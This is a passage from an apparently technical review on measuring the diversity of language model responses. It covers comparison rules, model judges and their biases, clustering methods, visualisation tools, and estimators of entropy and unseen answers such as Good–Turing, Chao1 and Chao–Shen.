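The choice of wrong answers in training mattered more than the choice of encoder. Replacing them with answers to unrelated questions lowered the mean AUROC to 0.705, while starting from six different encoders gave values between 0.750 and 0.759. Leaving out the question lowered the mean AUROC only to 0.742, so most of the gain came from the training examples.

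AUROC measures how well the method finds errors, which is only indirect evidence that it judges sameness correctly. If a model repeats the same wrong answer twenty times, even a perfect comparison rule will find no disagreement, and the error will go unnoticed. The main comparison also did not test a prompted language model as a way to judge sameness. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 to compare sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with people's, and their entropy score reached a mean AUROC of 0.79. They used different models and questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a prompted model might have been a stronger competitor.

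The training assumption also limits where the encoder should work. The assumption is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "List a capital city in Africa", where Nairobi and Cairo are different correct answers, or for a request for metaphors about time, which has no correct answer.

### A classifier trained on human judgements

Open-ended prompts need another definition of sameness. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can give several different and useful answers. It counts two responses as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same.

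The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this standard. They used 1,000 to train a DeBERTa model to output "same" or "different", and kept 100 to test it. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the test pairs, according to the main text, though an appendix gives 71%. It separated the pairs much better than BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore did.

With only 100 test pairs, an observed accuracy of 79% is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 86%. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so at a 21% error rate the classifier would misjudge about 9 of them. Some of those errors would cancel out in an average over many prompts, but a consistent bias toward "same" or "different" would not. It would also help to know how often two people agree when they apply the definition, since we can hardly expect a classifier to do better than that.

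The definition is slightly asymmetric. Suppose one response recommends three films and another recommends only the first of them. Someone who has read the shorter list would benefit from reading the longer one, but not the other way round, and a single label for the pair can't record this difference.

Other researchers have since adopted the classifier. For example, *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to test whether reasoning in different languages makes a model's answers more varied. Anyone who reuses the classifier also adopts the original labellers' view of which differences are useful.

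### A language model as judge

The most flexible option is to give a language model the question and two responses and ask whether the responses mean the same thing. A researcher can put any definition of sameness in the instructions and change it without training a new model. For instance, Farquhar and colleagues asked whether one possible answer entailed the other.

How well this works depends on the task. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge read lists of five responses and scored each list by how the responses grouped in meaning. Two human experts had agreed on a score for each of 100 lists. The judge gave the same score for 66 of them and was within one point for 91. That is probably good enough for an average over many lists but rather rough for any single one.

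Longer texts are harder to compare. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 whether the reasoning was the same in 60 pairs of texts, each with one text in English and one in Chinese. GPT-5.6 agreed with the human consensus 58% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 63% of the time. In one pair, both texts reached the correct option, but one ruled out every alternative and the other went straight to the answer. All the people called the reasoning substantially different, but GPT-5.6 called it the same.

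The wording of the instructions can also change the verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 model judges on 880 items, each with two versions of the same request, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers subtracted that noise. If a judge's verdicts match 97% of the time on identical prompts and 92% on reworded ones, the effect of rewording is 5 percentage points.

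Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. Agreement fell most when rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, by about three times as much as on the next most sensitive task. The coherence task still had the largest drop when the researchers reduced the ratings to two levels. None of the tasks involved judging whether two texts mean the same, but the results are a reason to be wary of asking a judge to rate the similarity of two responses on a vague scale.

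Repeating the question and taking the majority verdict does not solve this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each on ten questions, and the majority verdict depended on the prompt for several questions. Changing the judge can also matter. When *Functional Entropy* (2026) used a weaker model to decide whether programs did the same thing, the AUROC for detecting faulty Python code fell by 0.023 for programs from one model and did not fall for programs from another.

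Model judges also tend to prefer text like their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, even when authorship was hidden. Judges also favoured answers from related models by about the same amount. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges' choices with human ones and found a similar preference in most cases. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured their own model family by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, but a third was 2.8 points harsher on its own family.

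Familiar style seems to cause much of this preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements picked from a shared list. The preference disappeared when no labels showed who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own still raised its score, regardless of who had made it.

All four of these experiments were about quality. The bias may matter less when a judge only decides whether two responses from one model are the same, because it has no reason to favour either response. It could matter more under the *NoveltyBench* definition, where the judge decides whether a second response would be worth reading. One simple precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the models under test. Another is to present each pair in both orders, because a verdict of "same"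 shouldn't depend on which response comes first.

### Sameness depends on the purpose

None of these instruments can determine which differences should count, because that depends on the purpose of the measurement. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are the same to a reader who wants a new story. To someone studying which names a model favours, as Smith did, they are different, while two stories with unrelated plots are the same if both heroes are called Marcus. An accurate *NoveltyBench* classifier would give that researcher the wrong answer almost every time.

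Some purposes allow a much simpler rule. In *Are all LLMs the same?*, the journalist Kayser-Bril (2025) compared different models' versions of world history by asking for lists of dated events and matching them by date, so no model was needed to compare meanings. This rule can match "First successful atomic bomb used in warfare" with "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima", although they have almost no words in common and neither strictly entails the other. Two lists from ChatGPT shared an average of 18 events out of 100, and a list from ChatGPT and one from Gemini shared 14. The rule would wrongly merge two different events on the same day, but anyone can understand it and check its matches.

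Whether two answers count as the same depends on what they are for. For code, *Functional Entropy* counts two programs as the same if they do the same thing, even if they are written differently. A teacher looking for copied homework would instead need to compare how the programs are written. Someone who only wants the year would treat the BSkyB answers as the same, but someone who needs the date for a contract would not.

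It is therefore best to write the definition, with examples of borderline pairs, before choosing a method for applying it. Two people can separately apply the definition to a hundred or so pairs from the actual response sets. If they often disagree, the definition needs work before any model can apply it. If they mostly agree, comparing their labels with the method's results can show how often the method is wrong, and whether it more often merges different responses or splits equivalent ones.

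## Grouping similar sentences

A comparison rule compares two responses at a time. To count how many different answers a model gave, a researcher has to use the results to sort the responses into *meaning groups*, sets of responses that say the same thing. A rule may match two responses to a third but not to each other, so the number of groups can depend on the grouping method as well as on the responses.

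### The greedy procedure

Kuhn and colleagues used a *greedy* procedure, which places each response once and never revisits the decision:

1. Put the first response in a group of its own.
2. Compare the next response with the first member of each existing group.
3. Add it to the first group that matches.
4. If no group matches, start a new one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no responses are left.

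The greedy procedure saves many comparisons. The ten answers about time form 45 pairs, but the procedure needs only 12 comparisons if the rule matches answers by what they compare time to.

The shortcut relies on one member standing in for its whole group. This can fail under Farquhar and colleagues' looser rule, which accepts entailment in one direction, as with the three answers about where someone lives:

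- A: "She lives in Paris."
- B: "She lives in Europe."
- C: "She lives in London."

When each new answer is compared only with the first member of each group, the grouping can depend on the order of the answers. For example, answer A may match B, and B may match C, while A does not match C. If the answers arrive in the order A, B, C, then B joins A's group, and C starts a second group because it does not match A. If they arrive in the order B, A, C, both A and C match B, so there is only one group. The entropy over the groups is 0.92 bits in the first case and 0 in the second, although the model gave the same three answers.

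Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups might depend on the order, but they found no noticeable problem when they inspected the results. Requiring entailment in both directions, as they did, makes such chains less likely. Their rule did much worse on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5, many of which were nonsensical combinations of words from the source passage. Only 61 of the 100 verdicts they checked by hand were right.

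Other versions of the procedure group the same chain differently. In *Propaganda AI* (2025), the software compares each ungrouped response in turn with every later response. The published pseudocode does not skip responses that already have a group, so a later match can move a response to another group. In the order A, C, B, Kuhn and colleagues' version leaves "Europe" with "Paris", while the *Propaganda AI* version moves it to "London".

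*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) groups individual factual claims and lets a claim join a group if it matches any member. If claim B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other, the order A, B, C gives one group, while A, C, B gives two unless the software also merges existing groups. To save time, the software compares each claim only with the claims that have the most similar embeddings. A second algorithm then breaks up the larger groups.

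### Connected components

Another method compares every pair of responses before grouping them, so their order doesn't affect the result. The software treats the responses as points and draws a line between each pair that matches. Points connected by lines, directly or through other points, form a group, which mathematicians call a *connected component*. "Paris", "Europe" and "London" always form one group under this method, because "Europe" matches both of the others.

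Merging every chain of matched responses into one group makes the method very sensitive to false matches. Suppose a model gives each of two different answers ten times, and the rule wrongly matches 2% of pairs whose answers differ. There are 100 such pairs. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and one is enough to merge the two groups. In the greedy procedure, a false match usually misplaces only one response.

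Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the rule misses 20% of true matches, a response that belongs with nine others loses all nine links about once in two million cases. The greedy procedure compares the response with one member of the group, so it would split the response off 20% of the time. Connected components therefore suit a strict rule, which misses true matches more often than it produces false ones.

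Some researchers nevertheless combine connected components with a loose rule. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that interpret images, uses a small Qwen model to judge whether each response entails the other, but the prompt says to ignore differences in wording or level of detail. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which tries to make models' responses more varied, uses a model's judgement of similarity instead, because strict entailment would separate nearly all long responses. It sensibly compares all pairs, since loose judgements may be inconsistent. But looser judgements also make it more likely that a chain of matches will join dissimilar responses, so large groups need checking.

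### Clustering embeddings

If each response has an embedding, a researcher can use a general clustering algorithm, which looks for responses that lie close together.

*K-means* starts with k centres. It assigns each response to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its responses, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It normally returns k groups whether or not the model gave k different answers, and different starting centres can produce different groups.

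*Hierarchical clustering* starts with every response in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, stopping when the distance between them exceeds a cut-off. Under *single linkage*, the distance between two groups is that of their closest pair, which gives the same result as connected components. *Complete linkage* uses the most distant pair instead, so no two members of a group can be further apart than the cut-off, which prevents long chains.

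Software can also choose the number of groups. *KnowledgeVIS* (2024), a tool for exploring the words a model predicts for a blank in a sentence, lets the user set a cut-off or picks the grouping with the highest *silhouette* score. If a is an item's average distance from the rest of its own group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group, then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Scores near 1 mean the groups are well separated. The score is defined only for two or more groups, so it cannot show that all the responses say the same thing.

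*DBSCAN* groups responses that lie in dense areas. A response with enough neighbours within a chosen radius becomes a core point, and a group grows from one core point to the next, taking in every response within the radius of each. The algorithm labels the remaining responses "noise". *HDBSCAN* uses a range of radii and keeps the groups that persist across many of them.

A *mixture model* assumes that the embeddings come from several overlapping clouds, usually bell-shaped, and estimates the centre and shape of each. It gives every response a probability of belonging to each cloud, which helps with borderline cases. But if an embedding has 384 numbers, describing the full shape of one cloud takes 73,920 values, far too many to estimate from 50 responses. Researchers therefore have to restrict the shapes or shorten the embeddings.

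*Spectral clustering* starts from a grid of pairwise similarities, which can come from embeddings or an entailment model. It uses the grid to calculate new coordinates that place strongly linked responses together, then usually runs k-means on them. The calculation also produces numbers called eigenvalues, written λ, which give a clue to the number of groups. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* describes a count based on them:

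number of groups ≈ sum of max(0, 1 − λ)

If the responses form k groups, with responses matching perfectly within a group and not at all between groups, the sum is k. Partial similarities can give a fractional number of groups, such as 2.4.

The methods also differ in how they treat rare answers:

| Method | What fixes the number of groups | What happens to a rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy or connected components | The comparison rule | It forms a group of one |
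| K-means | The researcher's choice of k | It joins the nearest group or uses up one of the k |
| Hierarchical | The cut-off | It stays alone if it is beyond the cut-off |
| DBSCAN | The radius and number of neighbours | It usually becomes noise |
| HDBSCAN | Mainly the minimum group size | It becomes noise or joins a larger group |
| Mixture model | The number of clouds | Its probabilities add up to 1, even if it is far from every cloud |
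| Spectral | The researcher's choice of k, often guided by eigenvalues | It usually joins a group, unless it has almost no links |

The researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed considered outliers, or rare answers, especially important for reliability and safety. A researcher looking for one dangerous recommendation among fifty responses should therefore read every response that DBSCAN or HDBSCAN labels as noise. Software often gives all noise the same label, and counting that label as a group would make ten unrelated rare answers look like one answer given ten times.

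### How well the groups match a person's

In their paper on semantic alphabet size, McCabe and colleagues made their comparison with a person's groupings on a set of 131 questions they call POTATO. Each question has more than one correct short answer, as in "Name a continent on Earth." They drew 100 responses per question from GPT-4o mini, and the person sorted the responses by meaning.

They used three scores to compare each method's groups with the person's:

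- *Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs on which the method and the person agree, whether both put the two responses together or both keep them apart.
- The *Fowlkes–Mallows index* ignores pairs that both keep apart. It multiplies the share of the method's matches that the person also made by the share of the person's matches that the method also made, then takes the square root.
- *Normalised mutual information* measures how much knowing a response's group under one sorting reveals about its group under the other. It is 0 if it reveals nothing and 1 if the groups are identical.

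Each score can be misleading on its own. If the correct groups for the ten answers about time are river (six), thief (three) and weaver (one), some imperfect groupings would score as follows:

| Grouping | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0 |
| All ten separate | 0.60 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Correct, except that "Time steals from us all" is alone | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

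Putting all the sentences in one group still gets a respectable Fowlkes–Mallows index, and putting each sentence in its own group gets a fair mutual information score, though neither grouping is useful.

These are the results for the POTATO questions on which the person found more than one group:

| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment judged by GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
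| Entailment judged by a DeBERTa model | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

DBSCAN performed about as well as entailment only at the smaller radii. At a radius of 0.15, its mutual information dropped sharply while its Fowlkes–Mallows index fell only slightly, as would be expected if it was merging answers that the person kept apart. The useful range of radii was narrow, and a researcher with a different embedding model would need some human labels to find it. Entailment has the advantage of having no radius to set, but it takes many more model runs.

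The paper's scores for questions on which the person put every response in one group are hard to interpret. DBSCAN's mutual information on these questions fell from 0.65 at the smallest radius to 0.25 at the largest, although a wider radius merges more responses and so should have helped. The comparison involves only short answers from one model, sorted by one person, so it is weak evidence about how to group paragraphs.

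### Splitting long responses into sentences

Long responses rarely match in full, because each makes several points and few make exactly the same ones. A researcher can instead split the responses into sentences, group similar sentences across all the responses, and report, for each group, the share of responses that contain at least one of its sentences.

Suppose a model gives these four invented responses to "How can I sleep better?":

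- Response 1: "Go to bed at the same time every night. Avoid coffee after lunch. Keep your bedroom dark."
- Response 2: "Avoid coffee in the afternoon. Keep a regular bedtime. Above all, no coffee after lunch."
- Response 3: "Keep a regular bedtime. Make sure your room is dark."
- Response 4: "People often tell you to avoid coffee after lunch. That is a myth. Keep a regular bedtime. See a doctor if the problem lasts."

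A method that groups sentences by topic might produce this:

| Group | Sentences | Responses that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a regular bedtime | 4 of 12 | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Avoid coffee later in the day | 4 of 12 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Keep the room dark | 2 of 12 | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| That is a myth | 1 of 12 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| See a doctor | 1 of 12 | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Response 2 mentions coffee twice, so counting sentences makes the advice about bedtime and coffee look equally common. Counting the responses that give each piece of advice corrects this, because response 2 then counts only once for coffee.

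The table still has a serious error because it counts Response 4 as giving the advice about coffee. Response 4 mentions that advice only to reject it, so only half of the responses give it. The rejection is in the next sentence, which means nothing on its own. Splitting also discards the order of the points and the overall stance of the response. Two responses could list the same arguments for and against buying a house but reach opposite conclusions, and their sentences would fall into the same groups except for the conclusion. If the conclusion matters, the researcher should classify it separately, using the whole response.

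Sentences within a response are not independent, because a model generates each one based on those before it. After mentioning coffee, for example, it may return to the subject or avoid repeating it. Fifty responses of ten sentences each are therefore a sample of 50, not 500. If 30 of the 50 responses contain some piece of advice, the share is 60%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Treating the sentences as 500 independent draws would wrongly reduce that error to about 2 points. Resampling whole responses, with all their sentences, avoids this mistake.

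Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, group sentences by their wording and by where they occur. Their algorithm, *positional diction clustering*, first scores the overlap in words between two sentences:

text similarity = (words of X found in Y + words of Y found in X) / (total words in X and Y)

The grouping algorithm works through pairs of sentences from most to least similar. It merges two sentences' groups if 1.5 × text similarity + position similarity is above 1.2 and at least 70% of the sentences in the merged group would come from different responses. The second condition stops one repetitive response from forming a group by itself. Sentences that match no others stay on their own.

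Using position helps align the parts of responses that follow a template, such as the greetings in a set of emails. But the algorithm also relies on word overlap, so it can merge sentences that differ in meaning and miss paraphrases. "Avoid coffee after lunch" and "People often tell you to avoid coffee after lunch" have a text similarity of 0.62, which is enough to merge them unless they occur far apart. "Go to bed at the same time every night" shares no words with "Keep a regular bedtime", so that pair cannot reach the threshold even in the same position.

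### Why plots can mislead

Researchers often plot embeddings as points on a flat surface and look for clusters by eye. The embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a two-dimensional plot has to distort most of the distances between them. At most three points on a flat surface can all be equally far apart, so if fifty responses all differ equally from each other, any flat plot must place some pairs closer together than others. A reader may mistake those pairs for groups.

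t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for plotting embeddings in two dimensions, mainly keep near neighbours together. They can therefore split a featureless cloud of responses into separate clumps, and the gaps between clumps are a poor guide to the original distances. Principal component analysis keeps the two directions in which the embeddings vary most, so it can place distinct groups on top of each other if they differ in another direction. It can also spread responses out by length instead of meaning.

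It is safer to form the groups from the original embeddings and use the plot only for display. Plotting the same number of random points with the same settings shows roughly how much clumping to expect when there are no groups.

### Tools that display the responses themselves

Some tools let people see the variation in the text itself. Gero and colleagues built one that shows responses in a grid and gives similar sentences the same colour. Another view in the tool lists similar sentences under each other and greys out repeated words. The researchers compared the tool with a plain list in a test with 24 graduate students.

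The tool had no significant effect when students chose and edited one of nine draft emails. When they compared 25 responses from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4, they listed significantly more differences with the tool, though they also spent longer on the task (9.7 minutes against 8.8). The researchers counted the differences the students listed, so the result does not establish that those differences would hold in a larger sample.

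In eight case studies, people used the tool for their own work. One participant found that a prompt for giving feedback on journalism failed once in 50 responses, which would have broken the application she was planning. A participant studying trademark law needed to see sentences in context to understand them. Some stories and poems varied so much that the algorithm found nothing to highlight.

Reif and colleagues took a different approach with GROVE, which merges matching or similar words from different responses into one diagram. Each response is a path through the diagram, so paths run together where responses agree and separate where they differ. Three studies compared it with a plain list:

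| Task | People analysed | More accurate display |
|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two response sets is more diverse | 36 | GROVE, by 12 percentage points |
| Answer detailed questions about 20 responses | 26 | List, by about 6 points |
| Find specific differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List, by 10 points |

In the first task, the correct answer was whichever set came from the higher temperature. As Tevet and Berant found with older models, temperature mostly changes wording, which a diagram of words shows well, so the result is weaker evidence that GROVE helps people judge diversity of meaning. The diagram also became unreadable for long, varied responses, such as stories about Seattle. Most participants liked the idea of combining the diagram with a list, but the studies didn't test this.

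For larger samples, Brath, Bradley and Jonker turned about 1,000 responses to one prompt into a mind map in *Visualizing textual distributions of repeated LLM responses to characterize LLM knowledge*. Names form the main branches and common sentence fragments the smaller ones, with size and colour showing how often each occurs. A map for the plot of *Alice in Wonderland* had many large branches, while one for quoits, a throwing game, had only small ones. The researchers did not test whether the maps help people. They also discarded any response identical to the one before it, in case it came from a cache. This would also remove some genuine repeats.

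### Checking the groups

The simplest way to check the groups is to read them. In a large group, the two least similar sentences are the most likely to reveal that a chain of similar sentences has joined different answers. Groups of one are also worth reading, because some will be rare answers and others will be rewordings that the rule failed to match. Mistakes in these groups affect later calculations, such as estimates of unseen categories based on how often each observed category occurs (Ma and Yang, 2025, *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*).

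It also helps to repeat the grouping with different settings. A researcher using the greedy procedure can shuffle the responses and run it again, and one using embeddings can try slightly higher and lower cut-offs. If the number of groups stays at five or six, the exact setting matters little, but if it ranges from five to fifteen, the researcher should report the range.

Neither check can establish that the groups are right, so a person should also label some pairs without seeing the software's groups. If most responses differ, few randomly chosen pairs will match, so it is better to draw some pairs from the same group and some from different groups. *What and Whose Knowledge?* used a language model for a similar pair of checks, asking it to rate the quality of each group and to look for claims the group should have included.

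## From groups to numbers: how many answers, how evenly spread, how many samples

Once a researcher has sorted a response set into meaning groups, the next step is to summarise the groups. The ten answers about time form a group of six (river), a group of three (thief) and a single answer (weaver). The most common summaries of that 6, 3, 1 split are:

| Summary | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
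| Number of groups | Count them | 3 |
| Top share | 6 / 10 | 0.60 |
| Pair agreement | (15 + 3 + 0) / 45 | 0.40 |
| Entropy | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.898 nats |
| Effective number | e^0.898 | 2.45 |

Entropy is in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the same split has 1.30 bits.

The *effective number* is the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy, so these three unequal groups are about as varied as 2.45 equal ones. *What and Whose Knowledge?* prefers it to entropy because its ratios are meaningful. If one model gives 10 answers equally often and another gives 20, the second model's effective number is twice the first's, but its entropy is only 3.00 nats compared with 2.30.

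### Rare answers and common answers

Some of these summaries depend mostly on rare answers and others on common ones. Suppose a model gives 100 responses in groups of 60, 30 and 10. The table shows what happens if the ten rare responses all say different things, or if the two large groups become equal:

| Groups | Number of groups | Top share | Pair agreement | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
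| 60, 30, 10 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 2.45 |
| 60, 30 and ten single answers | 12 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 3.09 |
| 45, 45, 10 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 2.58 |

Splitting the rare answers quadruples the number of groups but hardly affects pair agreement. Making the common answers more evenly spread lowers the top share and pair agreement but leaves the number of groups at three. The effective number changes in both cases.

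Ecologists have the same choice when they measure how varied the species in a forest are. They use a family of measures called *Hill numbers*, which *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies to pictures of places. If pᵢ is the share of group i, the Hill number of order q is

(sum of pᵢ^q)^(1 / (1 − q))

A higher order gives more weight to common groups. At order 0, the formula gives the number of groups, and as q approaches 1, it approaches the effective number. At order 2, it gives one divided by the sum of the squared shares. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) points out that only the most common group counts at infinite order. For the ten answers about time, the values at orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity are 3, 2.45, 2.17 and 1.67. Someone looking for unusual ideas needs a low order, while a high order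 is better for checking whether most users get the same answer.

### The chance that two new responses match

If a model gives answer i with true probability pᵢ, two fresh responses match with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, and the pair agreement of a response set is an unbiased estimate of that probability. The estimate may be too high or too low for any one set, but it is right on average, even for sets of two.

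Adding up the squares of the observed shares overstates pair agreement. For the ten answers, it gives 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, which is too high because it allows the same answer to be drawn twice. Ten of the 100 possible draws compare an answer with itself, and those always match. The error is largest for small sets of varied answers. Ten responses that all differ have a pair agreement of 0, but their squared shares add up to 0.10.

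### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* is the entropy of a model's answers over meaning groups instead of strings. Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced it, define the probability of a group c as the total probability of all the responses that belong to it:

P(c) = sum of P(response) over the responses in c

semantic entropy = −sum of P(c) ln P(c) over the groups

"Semantic Uncertainty" gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these strings is 0.94 nats. The first two answers mean the same thing, so grouping them gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy over the groups, called semantic entropy, is 0.33 nats.

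Researchers estimate the group probabilities from a sample. Farquhar and colleagues do this in two ways. The first adds up the model's probabilities for the sampled responses in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. The second, *discrete semantic entropy*, estimates each group's probability as its share of the sampled responses.

Suppose three draws produce "Paris" (with probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.2) and "London" (0.1). Weighting the answers by probability gives the Paris group a share of 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875, and an entropy of 0.38 nats. Counting them equally gives the Paris group two thirds and an entropy of 0.64 nats. Farquhar and colleagues also adjust the probabilities for length, because a long response has a very low probability even when nearly all of the model's probability is on one meaning. They acknowledge that this adjustment has little theoretical support.

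Plain counts do not require the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. They also suit models that reason before answering, because the probability of such a model's final answer is hard to calculate. Using counts seems to lose little. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* found that counts and probabilities gave the groups nearly identical shares on average. The probabilities helped mainly when a very rare answer appeared in a small sample.

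Published values of semantic entropy are not always comparable, because the original paper used a different formula from later work. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −ln P(c) over the groups, giving each group equal weight. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 1.34 nats, although three groups can't have an entropy above ln 3, or 1.10. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, explain that equal weighting would be valid if the software drew groups at random according to their probabilities, but is a mistake here because the software draws responses and then lists each group once. The later formula avoids this problem by weighting each group by its probability.

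### Why small samples make a model look less varied

Entropy calculated from plain counts is too low on average. If a model gives two answers equally often, its true entropy is 0.69 nats. Two sampled responses will match half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value.

The problem gets worse as the number of possible answers grows. If a model gives ten answers equally often, its true entropy is 2.30 nats, but the entropy estimated from ten responses averages 1.77, because ten responses include only about 6.5 of the ten answers on average. The effective number of answers calculated from ten responses can't exceed 10, even if the model can give thousands of different answers. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) identifies categories missing from the sample as the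 main source of the error.

The simplest correction, the *Miller–Madow* estimator, adds (k − 1) / 2N to the entropy, where k is the number of groups seen and N is the number of responses. In the example with ten equal answers, it raises the average from 1.77 to about 2.05 nats, which is still too low. In simulations, Ma and Yang found that plain counts and this correction both worked well when the sample was large compared with the number of categories, but did much worse when there were very many categories.

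### Estimating the answers that did not appear

The number of *singletons*, groups with only one response, gives a clue to how much is missing. The *Good–Turing* estimate of the chance that the next response will belong to a new group is

chance of a new group ≈ f₁ / N

where f₁ is the number of singletons. To see why this works, imagine that each of the ten answers about time had arrived last. Only "Time is a weaver" would have introduced a new idea, so the estimated chance that an eleventh answer does so is 1/10. Strictly, this is the chance for the tenth answer, but McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, note that the resulting bias is at most 1/N.

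The estimate is very noisy for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that changing one of N responses can shift it by up to 2/N, or 20 percentage points for ten responses.

One minus this estimate is the *coverage*, the share of the model's future responses that would fall into groups already seen. Dividing the number of groups by the coverage gives a rough estimate of the total number of groups. The result depends heavily on the comparison rule:

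| Comparison rule | Groups seen | Singletons | Coverage | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same idea | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Normalised match | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 10 |

A grouping rule that fails to match paraphrases creates extra singletons (groups with only one output), which make it seem that many more distinct answers remain unseen. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups outputs by wording, so it treats its estimates of unseen answers as upper bounds.

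Dividing by the coverage also relies on a doubtful assumption. Coverage is a share of probability, and the division treats it as a share of groups, which is right only if all the groups are about equally common. Unseen groups are usually rarer than seen ones, so there may be many more of them. Another common estimate, *Chao1*, also uses f₂, the number of groups seen exactly twice:

total groups ≈ k + f₁² / (2f₂)

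This gives 14 normalised strings instead of 10. The calculation doesn't work in this form for the three ideas, because none of them occurs exactly twice.

Some researchers also predict how many new answers would appear with much more sampling. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of the Good–Turing method to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model could produce but has not yet produced. The method combines the number of items seen once, twice and so on, up to k times. For predictions far beyond the sample, the estimated number of unseen items can't exceed about e^k times the number seen, so the choice of k limits the estimate before sampling begins.

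### Correcting entropy for unseen answers

The *Chao–Shen* correction uses the Good–Turing estimate to adjust entropy. It first multiplies each observed share pᵢ by the coverage C, which leaves some probability for unseen groups. It then divides each group's contribution by the chance that a group of that size would appear in the sample at all:

entropy = −sum of [C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / (1 − (1 − C pᵢ)^N)]

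The second step gives more weight to each rare group that appeared, to account for similar groups that didn't. "Time is a weaver" has an adjusted share of 0.09, and a group of that size appears in only 61% of sets of ten, so the step divides its contribution by 0.61. The correction raises the entropy of the ten answers from 0.90 to 1.06 nats and the effective number from 2.45 to 2.88. For normalised strings, the effective number rises from 5.0 to 8.9.

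The correction is weakest at the extremes. If there are no singletons, the estimated coverage is 100%, even if the sample is tiny. If every response is a singleton, the estimate is zero and the formula is undefined.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* therefore proposes a hybrid estimate of the number of groups, which is the larger of the Good–Turing estimate and one computed from the eigenvalues of the entailment grid. If every response is alone in its group, the hybrid uses only the eigenvalue estimate. The paper then replaces C in the Chao–Shen formula with the number of groups seen divided by the hybrid estimate.

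McCabe and colleagues tested the three estimators on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They calculated entropy from ten responses per question and compared it with a reference value from 100 responses, weighted by the model's probabilities. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over the five models:

| Questions | Plain counts | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
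|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (general knowledge) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (several correct answers) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all 20 combinations of model and question set, and Chao–Shen always had a lower error than plain counts. But the remaining errors are large. If the logarithms are natural, a mean squared error of 0.77 means a typical error of about 0.88 nats, enough to make the effective number wrong by a factor of 2.4.

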